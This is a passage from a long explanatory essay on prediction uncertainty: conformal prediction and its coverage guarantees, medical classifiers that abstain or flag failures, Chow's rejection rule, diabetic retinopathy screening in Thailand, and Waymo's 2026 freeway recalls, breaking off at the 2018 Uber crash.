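A doctor prescribes a drug for high blood pressure and tells the patient, "you can expect your blood pressure to go down by 10–15mmHg". Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use this example to ask what it could mean for such a range to be 95% reliable. If the patient comes from the same population as the past patients, existing methods can make the range right for 95% of patients on average, with hardly any other assumptions. The patient would like the range to have a 95% chance of being right for someone of her own age, family history and symptoms, which is much harder to guarantee.

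### A range from nineteen past patients

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, turns the predictions of any model into ranges with a guaranteed error rate. The simplest version is *split conformal prediction*:

1. Divide the past patients at random into two groups. Use the first to fit a model that predicts the fall in blood pressure, μ(x), from a patient's features x.
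2. For each of the n patients in the second group, the *calibration set*, compute the residual |y − μ(x)|, which is the size of the model's error.
3. Sort the residuals from smallest to largest. Multiply n + 1 by 0.95, round up, and take the residual at that position as the cutoff q.
4. Give the new patient the range μ(x) ± q.

Suppose that there are 19 calibration patients, with these residuals in mmHg:

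0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5

Since 20 × 0.95 = 19, the cutoff is the 19th residual, which is the largest, 2.5. If the model predicts a fall of 12.5 for the new patient, the doctor tells her to expect a fall of 10 to 15. With 18 calibration patients, step 3 would require a 19th residual that doesn't exist, so the range would be infinite. With 99, the cutoff would be the 95th residual, so the sizes of the four largest would no longer affect it.

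The guarantee follows from exchangeability. The doctor fitted the model without the new patient or the 19 calibration patients, so every ordering of their 20 residuals is equally likely. The range is wrong only if the new patient's residual is the largest, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%. If the doctor had fitted the model on the calibration patients too, their residuals would tend to be smaller than the new patient's, and the argument would fail.

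This proof works for any model and any distribution of blood pressure. A bad model still has 95% coverage, but its ranges are wider. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves which version gives the smallest ranges on average. That version scores each possible outcome y by the inverse of its probability density given x, instead of using residuals. Nobody knows that density, but a better model can estimate it more closely.

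### Who bears the five percent

The 95% is an average over new patients and over the calibration sets the doctor might have drawn, although she has only one set. With 19 calibration patients, the true coverage is the share of all patients whose residuals are no larger than the largest of the 19. It is below 90% if all 19 come from the 90% of patients with the smallest residuals, which has probability 0.9^19, or 13.5%.

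More calibration patients reduce this risk. According to the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the coverage for one calibration set of independent cases has a mean of 1 − α and a variance of about α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the permitted error rate and n is the number of calibration patients. With 999 patients and α = 5%, the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points, so the true coverage is nearly always between 93% and 97%. A doctor with fewer patients can choose a higher cutoff. If she uses the largest of 45 residuals, her coverage has just under a 10% chance (0.95^45) of being below 95%.

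But a larger calibration set does not change how the errors are distributed among patients. Suppose that 5% of patients are under 25, and that the drug affects them so differently that the model's error is larger for each of them than for anyone older. With a large calibration set, the cutoff will be close to the boundary between the two groups. The range is then right for practically every older patient and wrong for practically every younger one:

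0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%.

The guarantee holds overall, but a 22-year-old gets a range that is almost certainly wrong. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) describes a similar danger in drug discovery, where ranges for how strongly candidate molecules bind to their target can be right 95% of the time overall and still be too narrow for the most promising molecules.

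What split conformal prediction provides is *marginal coverage*:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.95,

where C(X) is the range and the probability is an average over all patients. The patient would prefer *conditional coverage*:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x) ≥ 0.95 for every x.

This would make patients with exactly her features the reference class, but it would still average over facts missing from her file, such as whether she will remember to take the pills.

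Ordinary linear regression has long provided conditional coverage under strong assumptions. As Tibshirani and colleagues explain, the textbook prediction interval has exactly 95% coverage at every x if the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normally distributed noise with the same spread for everyone. Under those assumptions, data on 60-year-olds help predict outcomes for 22-year-olds. If the drug works differently in young people, the assumptions are false and the guarantee does not apply.

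### Why nobody can promise 95% at every x

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful form of conditional coverage is possible without such assumptions. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible population, its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every x, except for values of x that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

To see why, suppose the features include measurements so fine that no past patient exactly matches the new one. Take a region around her features so small that it contains only one patient in a million, and compare two populations that are identical outside it. In the first, patients inside the region respond to the drug like everyone else. In the second, the drug lowers each of these patients' blood pressure by exactly 40 mmHg.

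If the doctor has data on 1,000 past patients, the chance that any of them come from the region is at most 0.1%. The data therefore almost always look the same in both populations, and the method has almost the same chance of producing any given range. The range must include 40 with a probability of at least 95% in the second population, so it must include 40 with a probability of at least 94.9% in the first. The same argument works for 41, for −200 and for every other number, and a range that has at least a 94.9% chance of including each number has infinite expected length.

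Blood pressure cannot fall by 10,000 mmHg, but even if the doctor knows only that the change will be between a rise of 20 mmHg and a fall of 60, her ranges would still have to cover about 95% of that span on average. Barber and colleagues describe a method that achieves conditional coverage without using any data, by returning all possible values with a probability of 95% and no values otherwise.

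The proof relies on populations in which nearly identical patients respond in completely different ways. If the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with x, some methods approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. But a finite sample cannot establish that the change is smooth, and the result may be of little use for the sample a doctor has. The proof also does not apply if the doctor records only sex and age group, because many past patients then share each x. Coverage for every x would then mean coverage for each of a few broad groups.

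### The price of covering every large group

A doctor might accept bad ranges for a few rare patients, as long as no large group gets them. Barber and colleagues therefore studied a weaker requirement, that coverage be at least 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however one defines the group.

A crude way to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients is to use 99.5% ranges for everyone. Only 0.5% of patients then get a wrong range, and even if they all belong to the same 10% group, the error rate in that group is 0.5/10, or 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give this guarantee with substantially shorter ranges on average. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, 99.5% ranges are 43% wider than 95% ranges. Extending the guarantee to every group of at least 1% would require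 99.95% ranges, which are 78% wider than 95% ranges.

A guarantee for "every group" is difficult to meet because it covers groups that nobody could identify in advance. In a very long list of patients, no two of whom have the same features, one such group is the 10% with the most surprising outcomes. Because each patient's features are unique, features alone can define this group, as the patients with exactly these weights and blood values. The method cannot identify those features in advance, but its ranges must still be right for 95% of the patients in the group. They can therefore miss only 5% of the most surprising tenth of outcomes, or 0.5% of all outcomes.

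### Groups and neighborhoods chosen in advance

Few doctors would worry about a group defined by such a list. A doctor who names the groups that matter before looking at the calibration data can calibrate each one separately. For patients under 25, the doctor would use only the residuals of past patients under 25. The range for a 22-year-old would become wider, and ranges calculated this way would be right for 95% of patients in her age group. The patients within each group must be exchangeable, and there must be enough of them. A finite 95% range requires at least 19 calibration patients under 25, so if they make up 5% of the population, the doctor needs about 380 calibration patients in all.

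Many groups overlap. For a 22-year-old with diabetes, Barber and colleagues would compute a cutoff, with a small correction, for each sufficiently large group she belongs to, and use the largest cutoff. Coverage is then at least 95% both among patients under 25 and among diabetics. But there is no guarantee for diabetics under 25 unless the doctor has also named them as a group. The ranges can also be wider than necessary.

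The groups can also be neighborhoods, each containing all patients within some distance of a given point. Someone then has to decide how to measure the distance between patients. With few features and many past cases, the ranges come close to the best this type of method could achieve. But if the number of measurements per case is more than twice the number of past cases, covering every neighborhood that contains at least 10% of patients requires ranges as wide as covering every group of that size. A collection of 1,000 cases with 3,072 measurements each, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, would exceed this limit.

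### When the mix of patients changes

Exchangeability fails if the new patients differ from the old ones as a group. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to repair the guarantee if the mix of features has changed in a known way. They give each calibration residual a weight,

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

and choose the cutoff from the weighted residuals, with the new patient's own weight included in the total.

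Suppose the doctor moves to a clinic near a university, where half of the patients are under 25 instead of 5%. Each residual from a younger patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each from an older patient a weight of 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53. The unequal weights make the calibration set less informative. A common rule of thumb for its effective size is (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 calibration patients, 50 of them under 25, the effective size is about 190.

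The researchers tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, with a target of 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary split conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without a shift and 82.2% after they changed the mix of inputs. Weighting raised it to 90.8%. They knew the exact weights because they had created the shift. A clinic would have to estimate the weights from the features of many new patients, though it wouldn't need their outcomes.

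The method works only for a pure covariate shift, and we cannot confirm from the features alone that a shift is of this kind, as the X-rays from two hospitals showed. Every kind of new patient must also have been possible among the old ones. The adjusted guarantee is still an average, now over the new clinic's patients.

Gibbs and colleagues developed a method that covers many possible changes at once. They start from the fact that conditional coverage is equivalent to

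E[f(X) (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − 0.95)] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{…} is 1 if the range is right and 0 if it is wrong. If f is always 1, the equation gives marginal coverage. If f is 1 for patients under 25 and 0 for others, it gives coverage for that age group. Any other f that is never negative describes a change in the mix of patients, with f as the weights. Nobody can satisfy the equation for every f, so the doctor chooses a smaller collection of functions that matter to her.

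The method then replaces the single cutoff q with a formula, such as

q(x) = b₀ + b₁ (under 25) + b₂ (diabetic),

where each bracket is 1 or 0. It fits the numbers b so that 5% of residuals lie above the cutoff. If more than 5% of the younger patients' residuals were above it, increasing b₁ would improve the fit, so the best fit balances the errors within each named group. To preserve exchangeability, the method includes the new patient in the fit with a trial outcome. Her range consists of all trial outcomes whose residual is no larger than the fitted cutoff.

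For a finite list of groups, which may overlap, coverage in each group is at least 95%. If the residuals vary continuously, it exceeds 95% by at most the number of groups divided by the product of n + 1 and the group's share of the population, where n is the number of calibration patients. With 10,000 calibration patients and five groups, coverage for a group that makes up 5% of patients is between 95% and 96%. The ranges remain valid if the proportions of the named groups change. But if the formula has more adjustable numbers than there are calibration patients, it can fit any trial outcome, and the range becomes infinite.

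For richer collections of functions, Gibbs and colleagues limit how flexible the cutoff can be and estimate the resulting error in coverage. They tested this by predicting rates of violent crime in American communities, with a target of 90% coverage. Ordinary split conformal prediction reached 90% overall but not when they weighted communities by the size of their racial groups. The new method reached 90% for all four racial groups they had specified. They had not asked for exact coverage by age or income, and the method's estimates showed that it covered older communities too rarely and rich ones too often. These estimates were close to the actual coverage at the two points they checked. But the neighborhoods in this test were large, with an effective size of about 275 of the 694 test communities, so the estimates reveal little about any one community.

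### Limiting how bad the exceptions can be

The guarantee in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) controls the root mean square of local error rates instead of their plain average. The local rate at each x is the error rate averaged over patients similar to x.

Squaring gives more weight to large local error rates. If the range is always wrong for 5% of patients and always right for the others, the average error rate is 5%, but the root mean square is √0.05, or 22%. A method that keeps the root mean square at 5% therefore cannot make all its errors on patients under 25, as long as the neighborhoods don't mix them with older patients. With a root mean square of 5%, at most 1% of neighborhoods can have an error rate above 50%, since (0.05/0.5)² = 0.01, whereas with a plain average of 5%, up to 10% can.

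The guarantee is exact for finite samples and requires only that patients be drawn independently from one population. In experiments where ordinary conformal prediction already had good conditional coverage, the new ranges were about as wide as the ordinary ones. But the guarantee does not identify the neighborhoods with high error rates, and an individual patient may differ from her neighbors. Lee and Ren also describe a related method by Hore and Barber, which makes small random changes to the patient's features and guarantees coverage given the altered features. That is hard to interpret for a patient, who has the original features.

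### Lung cancer slides with a filter

Conformal prediction also works for classifiers, where it gives the patient a set of labels instead of a range. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, use it in TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes two types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, from microscope slides of tumors. The score of a label is 1 minus the probability that the network gives it. If the cutoff computed from the calibration patients is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A slide with probabilities of 80% and 20% gets one label, while a slide with 60% and 40% gets both. Getting both labels amounts to abstention, and the slide goes to a pathologist.

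In one experiment, the researchers calibrated the system on 100 patients and tested it on 89, repeating this with many random splits. The original network misclassified about 14 of the 89. With a 95% target, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 and misclassified fewer than 4. A set with both labels always counts as correct, so all the errors fell among the roughly 74 patients who got a definite answer, and about 5% of those answers were wrong. Part of the improvement came from other changes to the network, including a step that discards uninformative parts of each slide.

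The network also worked with patients from a second collection of slides, after the researchers recalibrated it on 100 of them. Conformal prediction requires the calibration patients to resemble the new ones, but the patients used to train the network can come from elsewhere. If the network is less accurate in the new population, the system abstains more often. The paper's formula states the guarantee for each individual slide, but the procedure provides only marginal coverage, which is an average across slides.

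Calibrating on cancer patients cannot help with a slide that shows no cancer, because both labels are wrong. TRUECAM therefore first computes an OOD score, similar to those for the cat-and-dog classifier, and rejects slides that look too unlike its training data. It uses a network designed to keep dissimilar images apart in its learned representation. To test this filter, Zhang and colleagues used 218 slides of normal tissue taken from near lung tumors. In an equal mix of cancer and normal slides, coverage without the filter was 47.7%, against a target of 95%. This is roughly the result expected if the prediction sets were right for 95% of cancer slides and almost never for normal ones.

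When the filter's threshold was set to catch 98% of the normal slides, coverage rose to 93.1%, but the filter also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. Out of 1,000 slides of each kind, 869 cancer slides and 20 normal ones would pass. If the system is right about 95% of those cancer slides, its coverage is 826/889, or 92.9%, close to the reported figure. Larger networks trained on many kinds of tissue separated the two kinds of slide better, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993, compared with 0.960 for the smaller network.

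Like the supermarket's fruit detector, the filter is less useful when foreign cases are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 slides show normal tissue. The filter would raise coverage only from about 94% to about 95%, and the smaller network would reject 98 normal slides and about 1,300 cancer slides, all of which a pathologist would have to examine. Catching the 98 may still be worth the effort, since each could otherwise lead to a diagnosis of cancer in healthy tissue.

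For foreign slides that get past the filter, TRUECAM uses *conformal risk control*, an extension of conformal prediction that can limit other kinds of error. It adjusts the cutoff on a calibration set that contains both foreign and ordinary slides. As the share of foreign slides rose in the tests, the system abstained more often, and coverage stayed close to 95%. This works if a hospital's foreign slides resemble those in the calibration set and are about as common. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold chosen in testing may perform worse in a hospital, where unexpected kinds of slide may appear.

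## A check for failed liver scans in hospital use

In the lung cancer tests, researchers had deliberately mixed in normal tissue. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* (Bennett, Woodland and colleagues, 2026) instead studied scans from routine care and a model already in use at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The model outlines the liver in a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, by classifying every small cube of the scan as liver or not liver. Doctors use these outlines to measure the liver and plan surgery. The study's goal was a check that flags bad outlines, whether or not the scan is unusual.

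### Eighteen bad outlines

They took one scan each from 400 patients in the hospital's own database and 100 external patients, whose scans came from 69 sites in seven countries. Nobody had drawn correct outlines for these scans, so two radiologists and a radiology researcher rated the model's outlines on a five-point scale. An outline failed if at least two of the three readers thought it needed corrections on 10% or more of the liver's image slices.

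By this standard, 13 internal outlines (3%) and 5 external ones (5%) failed. The most common mistake was leaving out part of an enlarged left lobe. The model also failed on some patients with several cysts or tumors, a distended stomach, or a vein to the liver that doctors had deliberately blocked.

### Comparing five outlines

The hospital's model consists of five networks. Its developers divided 2,840 training scans into five parts and trained each network on a different four of them. The program normally combines the networks' predictions into one outline. The most successful check, which Bennett and colleagues introduced, also compares the five separate outlines:

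1. Form all ten pairs of outlines.
2. For each pair, compute the share of surface points that lie within 2 mm of the other outline's surface.
3. Average the ten shares and subtract the result from 1.
4. Flag the scan if this disagreement exceeds 0.0033, or a third of one percent.

An older version of the check compares volumes. For outlines A and B, it uses the Dice score,

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

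which is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Suppose that one network leaves out a 30 cm³ piece of a 1,500 cm³ liver and the other four include it. Four of the ten pairs then have a Dice score of 2 × 1,470 / (1,470 + 1,500) = 0.990. The average disagreement is 0.4 × 0.010 = 0.004, which is below the volume check's threshold of 0.0068. But if the missing piece affects 4% of the surface points, the average surface disagreement is 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.016, almost five times the surface check's threshold.

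The table shows five of the six checks in the study. The first three use all five networks, and the last two use softmax confidence and energy, the scores from the cat-and-dog classifier.

| Check | Internal failures caught (of 13) | Good internal outlines passed | External failures caught (of 5) | Good external outlines passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface disagreement | 13 | 88% | 5 | 77% |
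| Volume disagreement | 11 | 77% | 5 | 76% |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 10 | 63% | 5 | 54% |
| Softmax confidence | 7 | 80% | 2 | 52% |
| Energy | 4 | 85% | 0 | 60% |

Softmax confidence caught 54% of the internal failures and 40% of the external ones. On the external scans it also flagged 48% of the good outlines, so it did no better than flagging scans at random. The energy score flagged 40% of the good external outlines and none of the bad ones.

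### Why the networks disagreed

Five networks trained on overlapping sets of scans will draw nearly the same outline where those scans clearly determine it. Livers with very large cysts or many tumors were probably rare in training, so each network has to extrapolate from somewhat different examples, and the networks draw the boundaries in different places. They can also disagree at thousands of points in an outline, while a cat-and-dog classifier gives only one answer per picture. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test why the checks' results differed.

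The softmax score may have failed partly because it reduces a whole scan to a single number. In one failed scan of a liver with extensive tumors, a map of softmax confidence showed uncertainty in the area the model had missed. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, found that averaging a network's uncertainty over an image was usually among the worst ways to find bad outlines. Uncertainty is often high along an organ's border, so a large organ can raise the average even if its outline is good.

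Their benchmark covered five public collections of three-dimensional scans, including scans of hearts, prostates and brain tumors. The volume check was the best method overall. Mahalanobis distance was best at recognizing scans from unfamiliar sources on most collections, but was not among the best at finding bad outlines. Some scans from new hospitals still got good outlines, and some familiar-looking scans did not.

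Zenk and colleagues also found a kidney scan on which the networks agreed in outlining masses outside the kidneys, so comparing their outlines could not reveal the mistake. The liver networks could make shared mistakes too, because they have the same design and prepare each scan in the same way, and any two of them share three-quarters of their training scans. If the people who outlined the training scans had regularly left out large cysts, all five networks would probably do the same, and the check would pass the result.

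### Fifty-nine flags for thirteen failures

The check passes 88% of the 387 good internal outlines, so it flags about 46 of them, along with the 13 bad ones. A radiologist would review 59 scans instead of 400, and 22% of those 59 would need major corrections. Compared with having no check, this is worthwhile if missing a bad outline is more than 59/13, or about 4.5, times as bad as having to review a scan. The check adds almost no computation because the program already runs all five networks.

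On the external scans, the check flagged about 22 good outlines along with the 5 bad ones. Its AUROC rounded to 1.00, meaning it ranked practically every bad outline above every good one. A higher threshold would have avoided most of these false alarms, but nobody could have known the right threshold before seeing the failures.

Eighteen failures are also too few to conclude that the check never misses one. A check that missed 15% of failures would have about a 5% chance of catching 18 in a row. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the share caught, but only because it resampled the same 18 failures, all of which the check had caught. The volume check caught 16 of the 18 and ensemble uncertainty caught 15, so the surface check's advantage in catching failures could be due to chance. The evidence that the surface check was more accurate overall is stronger, because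 it raised fewer false alarms.

The researchers set the thresholds using a separate group of 400 patients, in which one radiologist had found 52 failures. They chose thresholds that maximized the share of failures caught minus the share of good outlines flagged. For the surface check, this difference was 0.64, compared with 0.88 in the internal test. On those 400 patients, the check therefore either missed some failures or flagged at least 36% of the good outlines.

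A stricter definition of failure may explain the gap. The radiologist who labeled this group also failed 10% of the internal test outlines, about 40, while only 13 failed by majority vote. Some of the 46 false alarms may have been outlines that this radiologist would have wanted to correct.

To set a threshold this way, a hospital first has to find past failures. If 3% of outlines fail, finding 52 failures means reviewing about 1,700 scans. Bennett and colleagues warn that a threshold may stop working well when developers update the model, and the hospital would then have to repeat the search.

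### When a refusal is worth its cost

Sending a flagged scan to a radiologist is a form of abstention. In 1970 C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should abstain. Suppose that a wrong answer costs L, a refusal costs r and a right answer costs nothing. If the most probable label has a probability p of being correct, answering costs (1 − p)L on average. The classifier should therefore answer only if (1 − p)L < r, or

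p > 1 − r/L.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a refusal is 0.2 times as bad as an error. The classifier should then answer whenever p is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. With only two labels, one always has a probability of at least 50%, so refusing is never worthwhile if a refusal is more than half as bad as an error.

In this formula, p is the true probability for cases with the same features, but a classifier has only an estimate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Suppose that calling staff to the supermarket scale costs 15% as much as a wrong price. The scale should then answer if p is above 85%. It estimates a 90% chance that red apples are conventional, so it answers. After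 the change of supplier, the true chance is 40%. Answering now costs 0.60L on average, four times as much as calling staff, but the scale still answers because its estimate has not changed.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) relates the best refusal rule to the gap between estimated and true probabilities. It measures a classifier's loss by −log of the probability given to the correct label. If q stands for the true probabilities and p̂ for the estimates, the average loss is

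H(q) + KL(q‖p̂).

The entropy H(q) measures how uncertain the label really is, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p̂) measures how far the estimates are from the truth. For the red apples these terms are 0.67 and 0.75, for a total expected loss of 1.42. If the scale's estimates were true, the expected loss would be only 0.33. Nobody can calculate the divergence without knowing q.

Changing the threshold is only a partial solution. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates have large errors, and proposed different thresholds for different classes. The shop could set a higher threshold for conventional apples, but only after someone had checked enough apples to find the problem.

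### Tumor types missing from the reference collection

Some hospitals use DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumor types, to help identify tumors. The most widely used program for brain tumors is the Heidelberg classifier. Its expanded version has 184 subclasses based on 7,495 reference profiles, according to the review *DNA Methylation Profiling in IDH‐Mutant Gliomas*. The program counts a score above 0.9 as a match. If the score were the true probability that the label is correct, this cutoff would be Chow's rule for a case where refusing to give a label is a tenth as bad as giving a wrong one.

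In *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026) tested the Heidelberg classifier and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) on samples from children treated in Qatar. The Heidelberg classifier matched 79% of 75 brain and spinal cord tumors to a broad tumor family, and the NIH classifier matched 92%.

The researchers also tested ten lesions that were not tumors. The NIH classifier gave four of them scores above 0.9 and labeled three of these as low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumor. One of the three was actually a malformation of blood vessels. Believing these labels could have led to unnecessary cancer treatment. The Heidelberg classifier gave most of the ten lesions low scores, and every score above 0.3 correctly indicated normal tissue. Comparing the two classifiers would have exposed all three mistakes,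 though ten lesions are too few to show how often this would work.

In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for tumor types missing from training. They trained one network on 65 classes of sarcomas and related samples, and another on 91 classes of brain tumors and related samples. For each class, the detector finds the main direction in which that class's training cases lie in the network's learned representation. It flags a new sample that does not line up with any of these directions. The AUROC was 0.976 with sarcomas as the ordinary cases and brain tumors as the foreign ones, and 0.957 with the roles reversed. A simpler detector that measured the distance to the nearest training cases did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.974 and 0.951.

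The two collections came from different types of laboratory array, so the detector might have recognized the equipment, as the X-ray networks recognized the hospital. Two results suggest that this was not the main reason for its success. Tumor types in both collections generally scored low even when measured on the other array, though somewhat higher than the training cases. The detector also recognized foreign tumors measured on the same type of array as the sarcomas.

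Those tumors were among 33 clinical samples that a classifier in clinical use had mislabeled. All 33 were of types outside the sarcoma training data. A neural network classifier gave 14 of them a confidence above 0.9, so they would have passed the usual threshold. The detector separated the 33 from ordinary sarcomas with an average AUROC of 0.976. This test is more realistic than comparing brain tumors with sarcomas, but it is small. Alom and colleagues note that the samples the detector accepted as ordinary were closely related to known types.

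A sample still needs a diagnosis when a classifier cannot place it. *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches* describes 16 glioma biopsies that the Heidelberg classifier could not classify. The researchers used a second program to compare them with another reference collection. All five samples from one group, higher-grade gliomas of no specified type, most closely resembled glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. But the comparison did not settle the diagnosis for seven less clearly graded samples: two resembled normal tissue, three resembled more malignant tumors and two resembled low-grade tumors.

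### Refused photographs in Thailand

To use Chow's rule, someone must know how bad a refusal is. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied this in 11 Thai clinics that used a Google program to screen patients for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, and results could take up to ten weeks. The program could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

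The program's developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and designed it to refuse poor ones. In the clinics, nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The program refused more than a fifth of the photographs, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients with refused photographs had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they believed a refused photograph showed a healthy eye.

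Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed the procedure during the study. Eye specialists began to review the refused photographs together with the patients' records, so that only patients who needed an appointment had to travel. This lowers r in Chow's formula. Suppose a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as needing a specialist to review a photograph, and a trip to another clinic is 20 times as bad. If every refusal means a trip, the program should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80%. If a refusal means only a review, the threshold rises to 99%.

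A refusal also harms some patients more than others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost c(x) for each case. A patient who lives near the specialist loses little by going there, but one who cannot make the trip may get no diagnosis, so a refusal meant to prevent a mistake can leave the disease undetected.

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) later reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The program caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a precaution, with about as many false alarms. The screening referred 31.5% of patients for signs of disease, poor vision or photographs the program could not grade. By March 2026, the program had provided more than one million screenings in India,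 Thailand and Australia, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026). If it had refused a fifth of these patients, more than 200,000 people would have needed another photograph, a specialist's review or a trip to another clinic.

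## Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes

A clinic can set an unclear photograph aside for a specialist, but a car at 65 mph travels 29 meters every second, so its software has to choose a safe action even when it cannot interpret the road ahead. On November 19, 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, filed two recalls with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). One was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that stopped for a police officer's hand signals but did not stay stopped. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so a recall usually means it changes their software.

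### Closed lanes in spring and fall

Waymo had already recalled cars for a similar fault in June. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company lists 13 events. In six of them, one on April 11 and five on April 19, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. By June 29 all of them had new software, intended to recognize construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow down when the car might be in one.

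The fault returned in the fall, with eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, according to the new filing (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On November 6, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 incidents.

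Another robotaxi tried to pass police who were slowing all traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". On November 18 Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The suspension is also the remedy for the closed-lane recall until Waymo has a better one.

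Each of the November recalls covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a press report that gives the June figure, 3,871. *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车* (2026), from the Chinese news site 界面 (Jiemian), reports that the hand-signal recall applies to software older than a September 17 update. Waymo therefore had a fix two months before it filed. The company called the recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

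Waymo has disclosed little about the causes. The June report leaves NHTSA's field for the cause of the defect blank, though elsewhere in it Waymo says that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. For the November recall, Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes and links to the filing. The training sample may have contained too few closed lanes, but these descriptions don't establish that. A car could also recognize the cones and enter the closed lane anyway because its planning rules treat a hazard in its own lane as more serious.

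### Cars that stopped and then drove on

In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for driving past stopped school buses, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Texas officials had counted at least 19 cases. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo also mentions features designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which suggests a conflict between two rules more than a failure to detect the bus.

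Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025, and said it believed the cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month. The installation had taken almost two weeks, so some of the cars involved may not have had the final version. By the time NHTSA opened a query on November 6, 2026, most of the reported incidents dated from after the fix. The count depends on how an incident is defined. In an earlier request for information, NHTSA also asked about cars that pass a bus as it begins to extend its stop arm, a broader category than the behavior covered by Waymo's recall.

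A May 2026 recall concerned flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop.

In the school bus, police officer and flood cases, the cars had already reacted to what mattered. An OOD detector that flagged something unusual ahead would have added little, because the cars made their mistake after reacting.

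### One pedestrian with four labels

A 2018 crash shows how software can detect an object and still respond wrongly. On the night of March 18, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a reconstruction of the crash in 2019.

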